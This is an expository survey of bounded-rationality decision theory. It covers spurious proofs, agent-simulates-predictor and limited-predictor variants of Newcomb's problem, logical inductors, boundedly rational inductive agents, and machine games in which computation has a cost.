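The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor forecasts what the agent normally does. An agent that normally one-boxes gets $1,000,000. When it explores by taking both boxes, the opaque box is still full, and it gets $1,001,000. It therefore learns to two-box, and then it normally gets $1,000. When it now explores by taking one box, it gets nothing, so it never learns to one-box again. A causal decision theorist would say that the agent has learned the right lesson, but a one-boxer would say that it shouldn't have relied on what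 happens when the predictor is wrong.

Later work on agents that reason about themselves relies more on probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent's properties persist over time. Earlier work on this question used agents that had to prove that their actions met some standard, which Löb's theorem made difficult. *Understanding Trust* instead uses agents that maximize expected utility. This avoids that problem, but as the Newcomb example shows, an agent with probabilities can still be wrong about the options it doesn't normally take.

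### Guarding a search that has to end

Real agents have no oracle, so *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) adapts the chicken rule to an agent that can search for proofs only for a limited time. The agent first searches for a fixed number of steps, and if it finds a prediction of its own action, it acts contrary to that prediction. Nesov calls this the *diagonal step* because, like Lloyd's program g, the agent contradicts a prediction about itself.

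Suppose the sound proofs about the two bills are at most L symbols long, and the agent also finds a spurious proof, also at most L symbols long, that the ten pays zero. Combining this with the sound proof that the ten pays ten gives a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent won't take the ten. If the diagonal step covers proofs of that length, the agent would find this one and take the ten. The system would then have proved something false, which a sound system can't do, so there is no such spurious proof.

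The drawback is that the designer has to know L in advance. A commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that L might depend on the length of the diagonal step, because that length is part of the agent's code. Nesov agreed that this was possible.

Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) removes the need to know L in advance. The agent searches until it has proved a payoff for every action, then sets L to the length of the longest of these proofs. Next, it looks for a proof, shorter than 10^L, that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest proved payoff. In simple problems, this limit is more than high enough to include the sound proofs and expose a spurious one. The method fails if the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the sound one.

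### When looking for proofs costs money

Spurious proofs can easily be much shorter than sound ones. In Slepnev's example, the world does a long calculation before it pays the ten dollars. A sound proof that taking the ten yields ten dollars has to follow this calculation to the end. A spurious proof can skip it, because it only has to establish that the agent takes the five. An agent that looks at short proofs first, which is usually a sensible way to save effort, can therefore find the spurious proof before the sound one.

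Suppose the agent finds the spurious proof after ten cents' worth of searching, and another dollar's worth would produce the sound one. It should keep searching, since it would gain $5 for $1. But it has already proved that taking the ten pays zero, so it estimates that the value of computational information, meaning the expected gain from further searching, is zero.

If the sound proof would cost another $8 to find, the agent should stop and take the five, though it would be doing the right thing for a bad reason. In a similar case that Slepnev describes, the long calculation ends in a payoff of zero instead of ten, so the five is the better choice, but the agent may choose it because of a spurious proof.

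The diagonal step is a poor remedy when computing is expensive. In a brute-force search, doubling the length of the proofs squares the number of candidates. If the agent has to check a million candidates to cover proofs of length L, it has to check about a trillion to cover length 2L. At a cent per million, the original search costs one cent and the diagonal step costs $10,000, to protect a gain of $5. A more efficient search would cost less, but it would still never find anything if the agent's formal system is sound.

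## Newcomb's problem with limited computing time

In Newcomb's problem, a long search can lose an agent money even if computing is free. The payout depends on a forecast of the agent's choice, and a predictor with little computing time may be unable to follow the reasoning of an agent that thinks for a long time.

The usual predictor has all the computing power it needs, which may not be much. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson points out that Alice needs only a bit more computing power than Bob to predict him. Researchers have also studied predictors with less computing power than the agent. An agent facing one of these predictors can lose money by being able to compute more.

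### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, devised a version of Newcomb's problem called *agent simulates predictor*, and Slepnev later formalized it as a set of programs. The predictor has time only for a short argument about the agent, and it fills the opaque box if it can prove that the agent will one-box. The agent knows the predictor's program and has time to run it to the end before choosing. Suppose it does so:

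1. The agent finds out what the predictor forecast, and therefore whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whether the box is full or empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. The agent therefore takes both boxes.
4. The predictor doesn't have time to run the agent's program, but it doesn't need to. Steps 1 to 3 are a short proof that the agent will take both boxes.
5. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

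A weaker agent can't finish running the predictor's program. It knows only that the predictor reasons correctly about it, so it concludes that the opaque box will be full if it takes only that box and empty if it takes both. It therefore takes only the opaque box. The predictor has time to follow this argument too, so it fills the opaque box, and the weaker agent gets $1,000,000.

Drescher's diagnosis is that the stronger agent stops treating the forecast as dependent on its own reasoning. Once it has run the predictor's program, it knows what the opaque box contains, as if the box were transparent. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes with or without the simulation, so the extra computing power doesn't change the payout. The problem arises for theories such as updateless decision theory, whose supporters want an agent that gets the million.

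The agent and the predictor can also differ in their axioms. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* describes a trade-off in which one program has stronger axioms and the other has more deductive power. Suppose the predictor reasons in Peano arithmetic and the agent in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent can then prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly, and it one-boxes. If the agent instead has the weaker axioms and more deductive power, it two-boxes and finds the opaque box empty.

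The agent with the weaker axioms proves that one-boxing would pay nothing, but the proof holds only because the agent two-boxes. One could defend the agent on the grounds that it can't prove the predictor's axioms are consistent, and so has some reason not to rely on the forecast. That defense covers the agent's uncertainty about the predictor but not its proof about one-boxing.

### A deadline for thinking

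Slepnev's *limited predictor problem* replaces the short argument with a simulation. The predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. If the program hasn't given an answer by then, the predictor assumes the agent will take both boxes.

Suppose N is one million.

| What the agent does | Steps it takes | Forecast | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 2,000 | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes | 2,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |
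| Takes one box | 3,000,000 | Both boxes | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | 3,000,000 | Both boxes | $1,000 |

An agent can think for up to a million steps without penalty, but a one-boxer that exceeds this limit loses the whole $1 million. An agent that has already exceeded the limit should take both boxes, whatever its decision theory, because it can be sure that the opaque box is empty.

An agent that doesn't know N has a reason to decide quickly. Suppose N is equally likely to be a thousand, a million or a billion. The expected payoff from one-boxing is $1,000,000 after 500 steps, about $667,000 after 2,000 steps and about $333,000 after two million. An agent that needs two million steps to conclude that one-boxing is right therefore loses two thirds of the expected payoff.

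Simulation may also change what causal decision theory recommends. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues for taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns in how people choose. But Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, you can't tell whether you are the real participant or the simulated one, and Neal concludes that causal decision theory then recommends taking only one box.

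Suppose you give equal chances to being real and being simulated, and you want the real participant to be rich. If you are simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box. If you are real, it costs you $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500. If the predictor can simulate only N steps, this holds only during those steps. Anyone still thinking afterwards is real and should take both boxes. The argument doesn't help in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, because the predictor's short proof contains no copy of the agent's thoughts.

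Neal also insists that participants must have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since their earlier thoughts could have influenced the prediction. He mocks one philosopher for setting a one-minute limit, because the philosopher's paper must have taken longer than that to write. The limited predictor problem drops the requirement for plenty of time, which raises the question of how an agent should choose if thinking for a long time is a mistake.

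### Proving the answer before time runs out

Slepnev wanted an agent that could read the description of any problem of this kind and work out what to do in time, which is harder than writing a program that prints "one box" and stops.

Slepnev's earlier agent, which uses the chicken rule, solves this problem easily because it leaves the difficult computation to an oracle that answers immediately. The agent itself needs only a limited number of steps, and it one-boxes successfully if N is larger than that number.

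Without an oracle, an agent that has N steps to search for proofs may run out of time because N itself takes many digits to write. Suppose N is a random number with 40 binary digits, so there is no shorter way to specify it. Any proof about the predictor has to quote the predictor's program, which contains N, so the proof is more than 40 digits long. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of fewer than 40 digits. If the agent tries them all first, at one step each, it uses up its N steps before it reaches the shortest proof that could help. A larger random N doesn't help, because each extra digit doubles both the time available and the number of strings to try.

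If N is huge but has a short definition, the proof can be short too. Slepnev describes an agent that keeps track of its own running time and succeeds if N is large enough compared with the length L of the proof it needs. In one version, N must exceed a double exponential in L, roughly 10 to the power of 10^L, so a proof of only three symbols would require an N of about 1 followed by a thousand zeros. With a limit of a million steps, this agent would be far too slow. Nobody could run it, but the result shows that a general solution exists for some versions of the problem.

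Slepnev concludes more generally that a program can choose how long to run as well as what to answer. It can work out how its payoff depends on both, pick the best combination and carry it out.

### Choosing a policy early

An agent could also decide how it will choose before it knows enough to work out the forecast. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, builds such an agent from a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The inductor works like a betting market in which simple programs trade on whether statements are true, and the prices serve as probabilities.

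The agent has time to run the market for n steps, and the predictor has time to run it for a smaller number, g(n). After a much smaller number of steps still, f(n), the agent uses the current prices to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the final prices and outputs an action. Since f(n) is smaller than g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent chose. The early prices don't reflect what the predictor will do, but they can reflect that its forecast will match the policy. The agent therefore chooses a policy of one-boxing and gets the million.

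The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns at least a 95% probability to one-boxing, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and earn about $50 more on average than by always one-boxing. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that probability, each percentage point of two-boxing gains the agent $10 and costs it $10,000, so the agent should always one-box.

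Demski calls this method "a dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how to choose f. One of his suggestions is the logarithm of n. If n is a million, the base-2 logarithm gives about 20 steps, which is early enough for almost any predictor to follow but probably too early for the prices to be very informative. If f(n) is too large, the agent already knows the forecast when it chooses its policy, and it two-boxes as before. *Predictable Exploration* recommends that the agent decide as early as it sensibly can, but acknowledges that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

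Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which an even earlier market determines how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that the same trade-off would remain, because to know exactly which information to ignore, you would need to have already thought about all of it or to have started with lucky beliefs. His argument seems right for an agent that has to handle every possible problem, but a designer who knows roughly how powerful the predictor is can choose a reasonable f.

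Early policy selection also fails in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but a troll blows up the bridge if the agent is crossing only as a random experiment, leaving the agent with 0. If the agent has proved that crossing yields 0, it will cross only as an experiment, so crossing does yield 0. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields 0, and it stays where it is. A slower-growing f only postpones this failure. Demski had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that it worked.

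An agent that relies on proofs instead of market prices has more trouble deciding early. It would have to stop after it had established that the predictor's proofs were reliable, but while its choice was still simple enough for the predictor to prove. Löb's theorem for bounded systems makes it unlikely that such a moment exists. A logical inductor has a better chance because it can learn to trust a stronger set of axioms without proving that they are sound.

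### Ignoring what you have worked out

The agent loses the million because it would act on the result of the predictor's program, not because it runs the program. It could therefore run the program and still take one box. To do so, it would have to leave $1,000 behind when it knows that the million is already there, which causal decision theorists consider irrational. It would also need a rule for which results to ignore, because an agent that ignored the results of all long calculations would gain nothing from being able to do them.

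One suggestion was for the agent to notice that any argument long enough to include the simulation leads to a payout of $1,000, and then look for a shorter one. Slepnev's formal agent couldn't do this, because it couldn't disregard a proof once it had found it. Nesov hoped that an agent with a diagonal step would decide before it had time to simulate the predictor, having proved only that the predictor would forecast one box if the agent took one box. But an agent that searches every proof up to a certain length will also find the simulation if the limit is high enough, so Nesov's approach again depends on stopping at the right time.

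Alex Mennen proposed a bounded agent that considers its possible answers early enough for the predictor to follow. If the rules also require the agent to hand in a full simulation of the predictor, the agent has to do the calculation it was supposed to avoid. Mennen suggested that the agent could split its answer into parts, deciding early about the boxes and leaving the simulation to a subroutine that the predictor could easily model. He had no good answer for a variant in which the agent needs the simulation as a key.

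A more serious difficulty arises if the predictor has stronger axioms than the agent. The agent is almost sure that it will one-box and that the predictor will prove this. It then asks what would probably be true if it two-boxed, and concludes that the predictor's axioms must be contradictory. Contradictory axioms prove everything, including that the agent one-boxes, so the predictor might have filled the box anyway. If c is the probability of this given that the agent two-boxes, two-boxing is worth

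$1,000 + c × $1,000,000

This is more than $1,000,000 if c is above 0.999. So an agent that trusts itself enough will two-box, and its trust will have been misplaced. Mennen accepted that his agent would behave well only if it didn't trust itself too much, which would be a severe handicap in problems that require several decisions in a row.

### Is it fair to pay agents for how they compute?

For any decision theory, one can easily invent a problem that it will fail. For example, a predictor could pay $1,000,000 only to agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Supporters of functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory, call a problem fair if the payout depends only on what the agent decides and not on how it reaches the decision. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition. In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong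 doubted that agent simulates predictor is fair, because the predictor may fail to predict an agent whose program is too complex.

One person who replied had defined three classes of fair problems, including one for programs with a halting oracle, but had found no such class for ordinary programs. Another proposed a long series of rounds in which the predictor is a logical inductor that can see earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually learn any regular pattern of behavior, so the agent's policy would matter, but not its source code.

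Repeating the problem makes it fairer but can also change it. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the agent will do what it did last time. Two-boxing then gains $1,000 now and causes a loss of $1,000,000 in the next round. An agent should one-box if it gives the next round more than a thousandth of the weight it gives this one, and a causal decision theorist would agree. In the last round, it should two-box.

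A third reply was that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, as agent simulates predictor does about bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a simple bargaining game. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human plays against an agent that can simulate her completely. She reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes and make the best of it, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this, writes 1 and gets a dollar.

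Critics of the example answer that it assumes a stubborn opponent, and that no one can get more than a dollar from a player who is certain to write 9. That is true once she has decided, but she writes 9 because she expects the agent to give in. If she knew that the agent would write 5 whatever it predicted, her best choice would be 5 too. The agent would then get $4 more by not simulating her, but against an opponent who wrote 9 regardless, it would get nothing instead of $1.

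The limited predictor problem seems fair, since agents that give the same answer in the same time get the same payout, and finishing early never hurts. People face similar time limits when, for example, they have to answer a job offer by the end of the day. The "agent simulates predictor" problem is harder to defend as fair, because the payout depends on what the predictor can prove about the agent's reasoning. But an agent that deals with other people can't avoid being judged this way.

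### Learning which promises to believe

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study an agent that faces a series of decisions and learns from the rewards, which range from 0 to 1. They do not try to say how the agent should make any single hard decision. In each round, it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward. The list might include every program that runs within a certain time limit.

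The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ is the reward, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far must end up at or below zero.

The other condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. If a hypothesis does this only finitely often, the agent can ignore it. If it keeps doing so, the agent must test it again and again by following its recommendation. The record of the hypothesis is

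Σ (rₜ − hₜ)

where hₜ is the promised reward and the sum covers the test rounds. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit, which means that the hypothesis keeps breaking its promises.

Suppose an agent chooses between the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills, with each dollar counting as 0.1. If it always takes the five and expects 0.5, it will meet a hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and because the promise holds every time, it can't go on taking the five. The theory doesn't depend on what an option would have paid if the agent had taken it, so a spurious proof can't arise.

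The theory also works for an agent whose environment predicts its choices. Suppose option A always gives a reward of ½, and option B gives 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent that always picks the better option can't exist here, because whichever option it knew it would choose, the other would be better. A boundedly rational inductive agent gets nothing when it chooses B. The hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a reward of ½ is always correct, so the agent has to get at least ½ on average, which it can do only by choosing A almost all the time.

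If the agent can efficiently identify an option that always pays at least a certain amount when taken, the agent will earn at least that amount on average. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, it therefore learns to one-box in Newcomb's problem. If rewards are scaled so that $1,001,000 equals 1, a hypothesis that recommends taking one box can correctly predict a reward of 0.999. When the agent tests a hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes and predicts a reward of 1, it receives only 0.001.

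The guarantee assumes that the predictor is right in every round, including the test rounds. If the predictor forecasts only the agent's usual choice, a one-boxer will learn from the tests to two-box, as happened with random exploration.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the amount of money it has. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that keep earning less than they promised run out of money, but each gets a small allowance that eventually lets it bid again. For example, if the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/n in round n and loses about 1 at every test, it can afford tests at around rounds 31, 83, 227 and 616. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that the average loss per round from testing approaches zero.

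An agent that considers every hypothesis within a time limit needs slightly more time than that limit. If the predictor stops at the same limit, the agent will sometimes still be thinking when the predictor stops, and one-boxing then pays nothing. If this happens in every round, the agent learns to take both boxes. The agent uses its hypotheses to decide what to choose, but not how long to think, so it can't learn to hurry.

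The theory's guarantees also hold only in the long run. An agent that has to bet on remote digits of π, and can't predict them better than chance, will eventually learn to treat each one as a coin toss, but it could bet badly the first thousand times and still satisfy the theory. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality instead requires the best program from the start.

### When two such agents play each other

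Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result showing that a wide range of outcomes is possible. Each player has a *maximin* payoff, the most it can guarantee itself with a fixed choice, whatever the other player does. In Lewis's prisoner's dilemma this is $1,000, since a player who takes the $1,000 always gets at least that. They show that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs on average, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will settle into a pattern as close to it as you like. They also show that no such agent will average less than its maximin payoff in the long run.

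Two of these agents can therefore learn to decline the $1,000 and receive a million each. Each agent cares only about the current round, so they don't decline it to protect their future income, as players in ordinary repeated games do. Instead, a hypothesis that recommends taking the $1,000 and predicts slightly more than a million has to fail its tests, which requires the other agent to often take the $1,000 in the same rounds.

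The theorem doesn't imply that any two such agents will cooperate. It also allows a pair in which we both decline in one round out of 100, and in the other 99 I take the money and you decline. I would average $1,000,990 and you would average $10,000, which is still ten times your maximin payoff.

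## Rock-paper-scissors and repeated prisoner's dilemmas when thinking has a price

The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem can learn to cooperate, and thinking never reduces their rewards. If every computation reduces the players' rewards, two players may have no stable way to play even rock-paper-scissors. But the penalty can also help them cooperate in some repeated prisoner's dilemmas where they would otherwise betray each other.

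Halpern and Pass extend their single-agent model to games. In a *machine game*, each player chooses a program that determines their action. A player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and on the complexity of everyone's programs. Complexity can mean running time, memory or program length. The complexity of other players' programs matters when, for example, a quiz contestant has to press the buzzer before a rival does.

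If player i chooses program Mᵢ and the others choose M₋ᵢ, the expected payoff is

Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ) = E[uᵢ(t, a, c)]

where t is the players' private information, a their programs' actions and c the complexities. The programs form a Nash equilibrium if no player i has another program M′ with Uᵢ(M′, M₋ᵢ) greater than Uᵢ(Mᵢ, M₋ᵢ). They form an ε-equilibrium if no player could gain more than ε by switching.

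Game theorists call the simpler machines in Neyman's earlier model *finite automata*. Each state has an action, and the opponent's move determines the next state. Neyman let players use states up to the limit without reducing their payoffs. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) subtracts a tiny amount from a player's payoff for every state the player keeps, however rarely it is used. In Halpern and Pass's model, the amount subtracted can also depend on the program's input.

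### Why rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If computation doesn't affect payoffs, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass instead subtract 1 from a player's payoff for using a program with a fixed move and 2 for using one that randomizes.

Suppose your opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Before costs, your three fixed moves earn:

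- Rock: s − p
- Paper: r − s
- Scissors: p − r

A random mix of rock, paper and scissors earns a weighted average of what the three moves earn on their own, so it never earns more than the best of them. The best fixed move also has 1 less deducted for thinking. Whatever your opponent does, you therefore gain at least 1 by switching from a random mix to the best fixed move, so neither player would randomize in an equilibrium.

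But no pair of fixed moves is stable either. If you both play rock, you each get 0 − 1 = −1, and either of you could get 1 − 1 = 0 by switching to paper. If you play rock and your opponent plays paper, you get −1 − 1 = −2 and could get 1 − 1 = 0 by switching to scissors. So the game has no equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass make a small mistake in their proof when they say that a player's best reply is the move that beats the opponent's most likely move. Against someone who plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, paper earns 0.01 on average but rock earns 0.18. The proof still works if the player switches to whichever fixed move is best.

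The same argument works for any extra cost of randomizing, however small, and not just for costs of 1 and 2 (Halpern and Pass, 2019, *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*). When the extra cost is small, though, the players can come close to an equilibrium. If a win is worth a dollar and randomizing costs an extra cent, two players who choose each move with equal probability can each gain at most a cent by switching programs. Halpern and Pass point out that switching also takes effort, and if that effort is worth more than a cent, neither player has a reason to switch.

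The game can also lack an equilibrium when randomizing does not itself reduce a player's payoff. Suppose only computation steps after the first 10,000 reduce the payoff. A program can toss a coin twice, play rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and start again on two tails. This gives exactly equal chances only if the number of tosses has no limit. A program that always stops within T tosses plays rock with probability k/2ᵀ for some whole number k, which is never exactly 1/3. But if the program plays rock after 10,000 tails in a row, the error is far too small to matter in practice.

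### What it costs to be unpredictable

In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays the same move, such as rock, takes less computation than one that randomizes, but an opponent who knows the program can predict its move.

Predicting your behavior may take effort for an opponent too. Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be truly random. Halpern and Pass explain this with a game in which the receiver can guess the direction of each serve or make no guess. A correct guess gives the receiver 1 and the server −1, and a wrong guess does the reverse.

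The server uses a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that turns a few coin tosses into a long sequence that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. Suppose there are 100 serves, and a receiver with limited computing power can guess each one correctly at most 50.1% of the time. Guessing gains the receiver at most 0.002 per serve, or 0.2 in total. If running the guessing program lowers the receiver's payoff by 1.1, the receiver does better not to guess. The server, who would face a heavy penalty for using more coin tosses, has no reason to change either, so this is an equilibrium. This result requires that good pseudorandom generators exist, which cryptographers derive from assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

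The server's choices only have to take too much computation to predict. Games between automata make it clearer how much that can be. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys results by Elchanan Ben-Porath about an endlessly repeated game between automata of different sizes. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, the smaller player, with n states, can choose a random sequence of n moves and keep repeating it. To remember the whole sequence, the opponent needs a different state for each of the 2ⁿ possibilities.

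Ben-Porath showed that an opponent gains almost nothing from extra states unless their number grows exponentially with n. If the number of states grows faster than 2ⁿ, the opponent can eventually win nearly every round. For n = 30, 2ⁿ is about a billion. Unlike a predictor with a copy of the program, this opponent has to learn the program by watching it play.

### When an equilibrium does exist

Halpern and Pass prove that a machine game has an equilibrium if randomizing is free. More exactly, players start with a finite list of programs that don't randomize, and each player may choose among them at random. The player then pays only for the program that comes up. The players' private information must also have finitely many possible values, and a program must be able to compute the payoffs and probabilities to any desired accuracy. The proof has four steps:

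1. Treat each program on the list as a move in an ordinary game, and subtract its cost from its payoff.
2. This game has finitely many moves, so by John Nash's theorem it has an equilibrium, possibly with random mixes.
3. The probabilities in that equilibrium might be numbers that no program can compute. But the conditions for an equilibrium are a finite set of polynomial inequalities, and a theorem of Alfred Tarski and Abraham Seidenberg implies that if these have any solution, they have a computable one.
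4. A program can choose with these probabilities by tossing coins to produce the binary digits of a random number between 0 and 1. It stops when the digits show which program's share of the interval the number falls in.

In rock-paper-scissors, each move reduces the player's payoff by 1, and choosing randomly among the moves now also reduces it by 1. If both players choose each move a third of the time, each gets an average payoff of −1, and neither can gain by switching strategies.

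Free randomization seems like a large assumption, since people find it hard to be random. Halpern and Pass defend it with the game theorist Robert Aumann's idea that the probabilities in an equilibrium are other players' beliefs about what a player will do. Each player may then run a fixed program, as long as the opponent is suitably unsure which one it is. This defense is good when players meet as strangers but weaker when they play repeatedly, because each can learn which program the other is using.

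Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai use the same rule in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*: the cost of a mixed strategy is the average cost of the strategies in it. Their example is a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each player can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. The table gives each player's average winnings after paying for the program, in thousands of dollars.

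| | Black buys A | Black buys B |
|---|---|---|
| **White buys A** | White 45, Black 35 | White 3, Black 37 |
| **White buys B** | White 43, Black −3 | White 1, Black −1 |

When both players have equally good programs, White wins slightly more often. Program B costs $40,000 more than A. It raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points, which is worth $38,000, and Black's by 42 points, which is worth $42,000, so only Black should buy it. Black then wins 87% of the time.

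This equilibrium doesn't need randomizing, but the method assumes that each player's cost depends only on that player's own choice. That assumption could fail if the players rented computers by the hour, because a slow opponent could raise the other player's bill.

### Games in which more computing always wins

A game may also have no Nash equilibrium when computing is limited but doesn't reduce the players' payoffs. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) studies players whose programs must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps can't exceed some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰.

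In their game, two players receive the same list of puzzles, and whoever solves more of them wins. Each puzzle asks for an input that produces a given output of a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Trying every possible input takes roughly n steps for the first puzzle, n² for the second, n³ for the third and so on. If your opponent's program has time for five puzzles, you can choose one that has time for six. Your opponent can then choose one that has time for seven. Every program in this race runs in polynomial time, so no program is best and there is no equilibrium. (The full proof has to allow for programs that find shortcuts, so it uses much larger jumps in running time.)

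The result assumes that sufficiently strong one-way functions exist. It also depends on how loose the limit is, because "polynomial time" sets no fixed maximum number of steps. Halpern and colleagues therefore add a game with a fixed limit of, say, 100 steps. The players first play matching pennies, then use their remaining steps to print characters, and whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. A fixed choice of heads or tails takes one step and leaves 99 for printing, while tossing a coin takes at least one more step. Randomizing again carries a penalty, this time indirectly through fewer steps for printing, and as in rock-paper-scissors there is no equilibrium.

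Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, remove the arms race by shrinking a player's payoff the longer the player computes. After t steps of computation, they multiply the payoff by (1 − δ)ᵗ, where δ is a small number. They prove that every game with bounded, computable payoffs then has what they call a uniform equilibrium, including the game in which whoever names the largest whole number wins the pot. In that game's equilibrium, both players spend so long writing down a large number that their payoffs fall to almost nothing. Both would do much better by writing "1" and splitting the pot, but then either could gain by writing "2" instead.

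### Counting to the last round

A charge for computing can also help players. Halpern and Pass use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | You get −5, the other gets 5 |
| **You defect** | You get 5, the other gets −5 | −3 each |

Suppose two players play this game N times, and both know N. In the last round they should both defect, since there is no later round in which defection could be punished. Because they will defect in the last round whatever happens before it, they should also defect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. In equilibrium they defect in every round, although people in experiments often cooperate.

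The strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If both players use it, they always cooperate. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2. To do this, a program has to count the rounds to identify the last one.

In Halpern and Pass's model, a program sees the other player's previous move without having to store it. Tit-for-tat therefore needs no memory, while counting does. Suppose any program that uses memory pays a charge of at least α, and a payoff in round m counts for only δᵐ times its face value, where this δ is the players' discount factor. Both players using tit-for-tat is an equilibrium if

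α ≥ 2δᴺ, with 0.5 < δ < 1 and N > 2

With δ = 0.9, the charge α must be at least 0.70 to support cooperation in a game of ten rounds, but only 0.011 in a game of 50. A charge of 0.1 is enough for any game of 29 rounds or more. Each player earns about 26 by cooperating for 29 rounds, so the charge is only about 0.4% of those earnings.

The condition comes from checking what else a player could do against tit-for-tat:

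- A program that counts and defects only in the last round gains 2δᴺ, which is no more than the charge.
- A program that first defects in an earlier round gains 2 in that round but loses at least 6 in the next, when the other player retaliates.
- A program without memory can't single out the last round, because after the first round it always sees the same thing, that the other player has just cooperated. If it defects at random, it is at least as likely to start in the second-to-last round as in the last. With δ = 0.9, and measured in the value of the second-to-last round, starting there loses at least 3.4, and waiting for the last round gains only 1.8.

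N has to be more than 2 because, in a two-round game, a program without memory can recognize the last round. It is the only round with a previous move to look at.

Cooperation can survive even if only one player loses utility by using memory. That player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Long games support cooperation here largely because discounting makes the last round worth so little at the start, not because counting to a large number is hard. If the players don't discount, the last defection is always worth 2, and Halpern and Pass must assume that the cost of memory keeps growing with the number of rounds, N. Counting to N takes about log₂N binary digits. At 0.1 per digit, the cost reaches 2 only in a game of about a million rounds.

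Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing players how many rounds are left, much as lap counters help competitive swimmers keep track. If people then defect more near the end, remembering the round was probably a burden. An independent test matters because, as they acknowledge, one can explain any behavior by assuming a large enough penalty for every alternative.

### When the threat costs something too

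The result also depends on tit-for-tat carrying no penalty for complexity. In Rubinstein's model, tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. If both players use it, neither ever defects, so each could reduce their penalty by dropping the second state and always cooperating. Tit-for-tat is therefore not an equilibrium, even when the penalty is so small that it only breaks ties. Once one player drops the second state, the other can defect without that player retaliating.

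Rubinstein's game goes on forever, and players care about their average payoff. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Rubinstein uses a slightly stricter standard than Nash equilibrium, one that also lets players replace their automata during the game. Players can't sustain full cooperation under this standard. They can only defect forever or take turns exploiting each other, which averages 1 each if the turns are equal. They can keep a threat only if the states that carry it out are also used in normal play. Rubinstein compares this to institutions that decay when nobody uses them.

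The same would happen in Halpern and Pass's game if reacting to the previous move carried even a small penalty. They say that their result requires programs as simple as tit-for-tat not to be penalized. This assumption is reasonable for people, who find it easier to return a favor than to keep count of 50 rounds. However, the size of the penalty matters less than how complex a program must be before the penalty applies.

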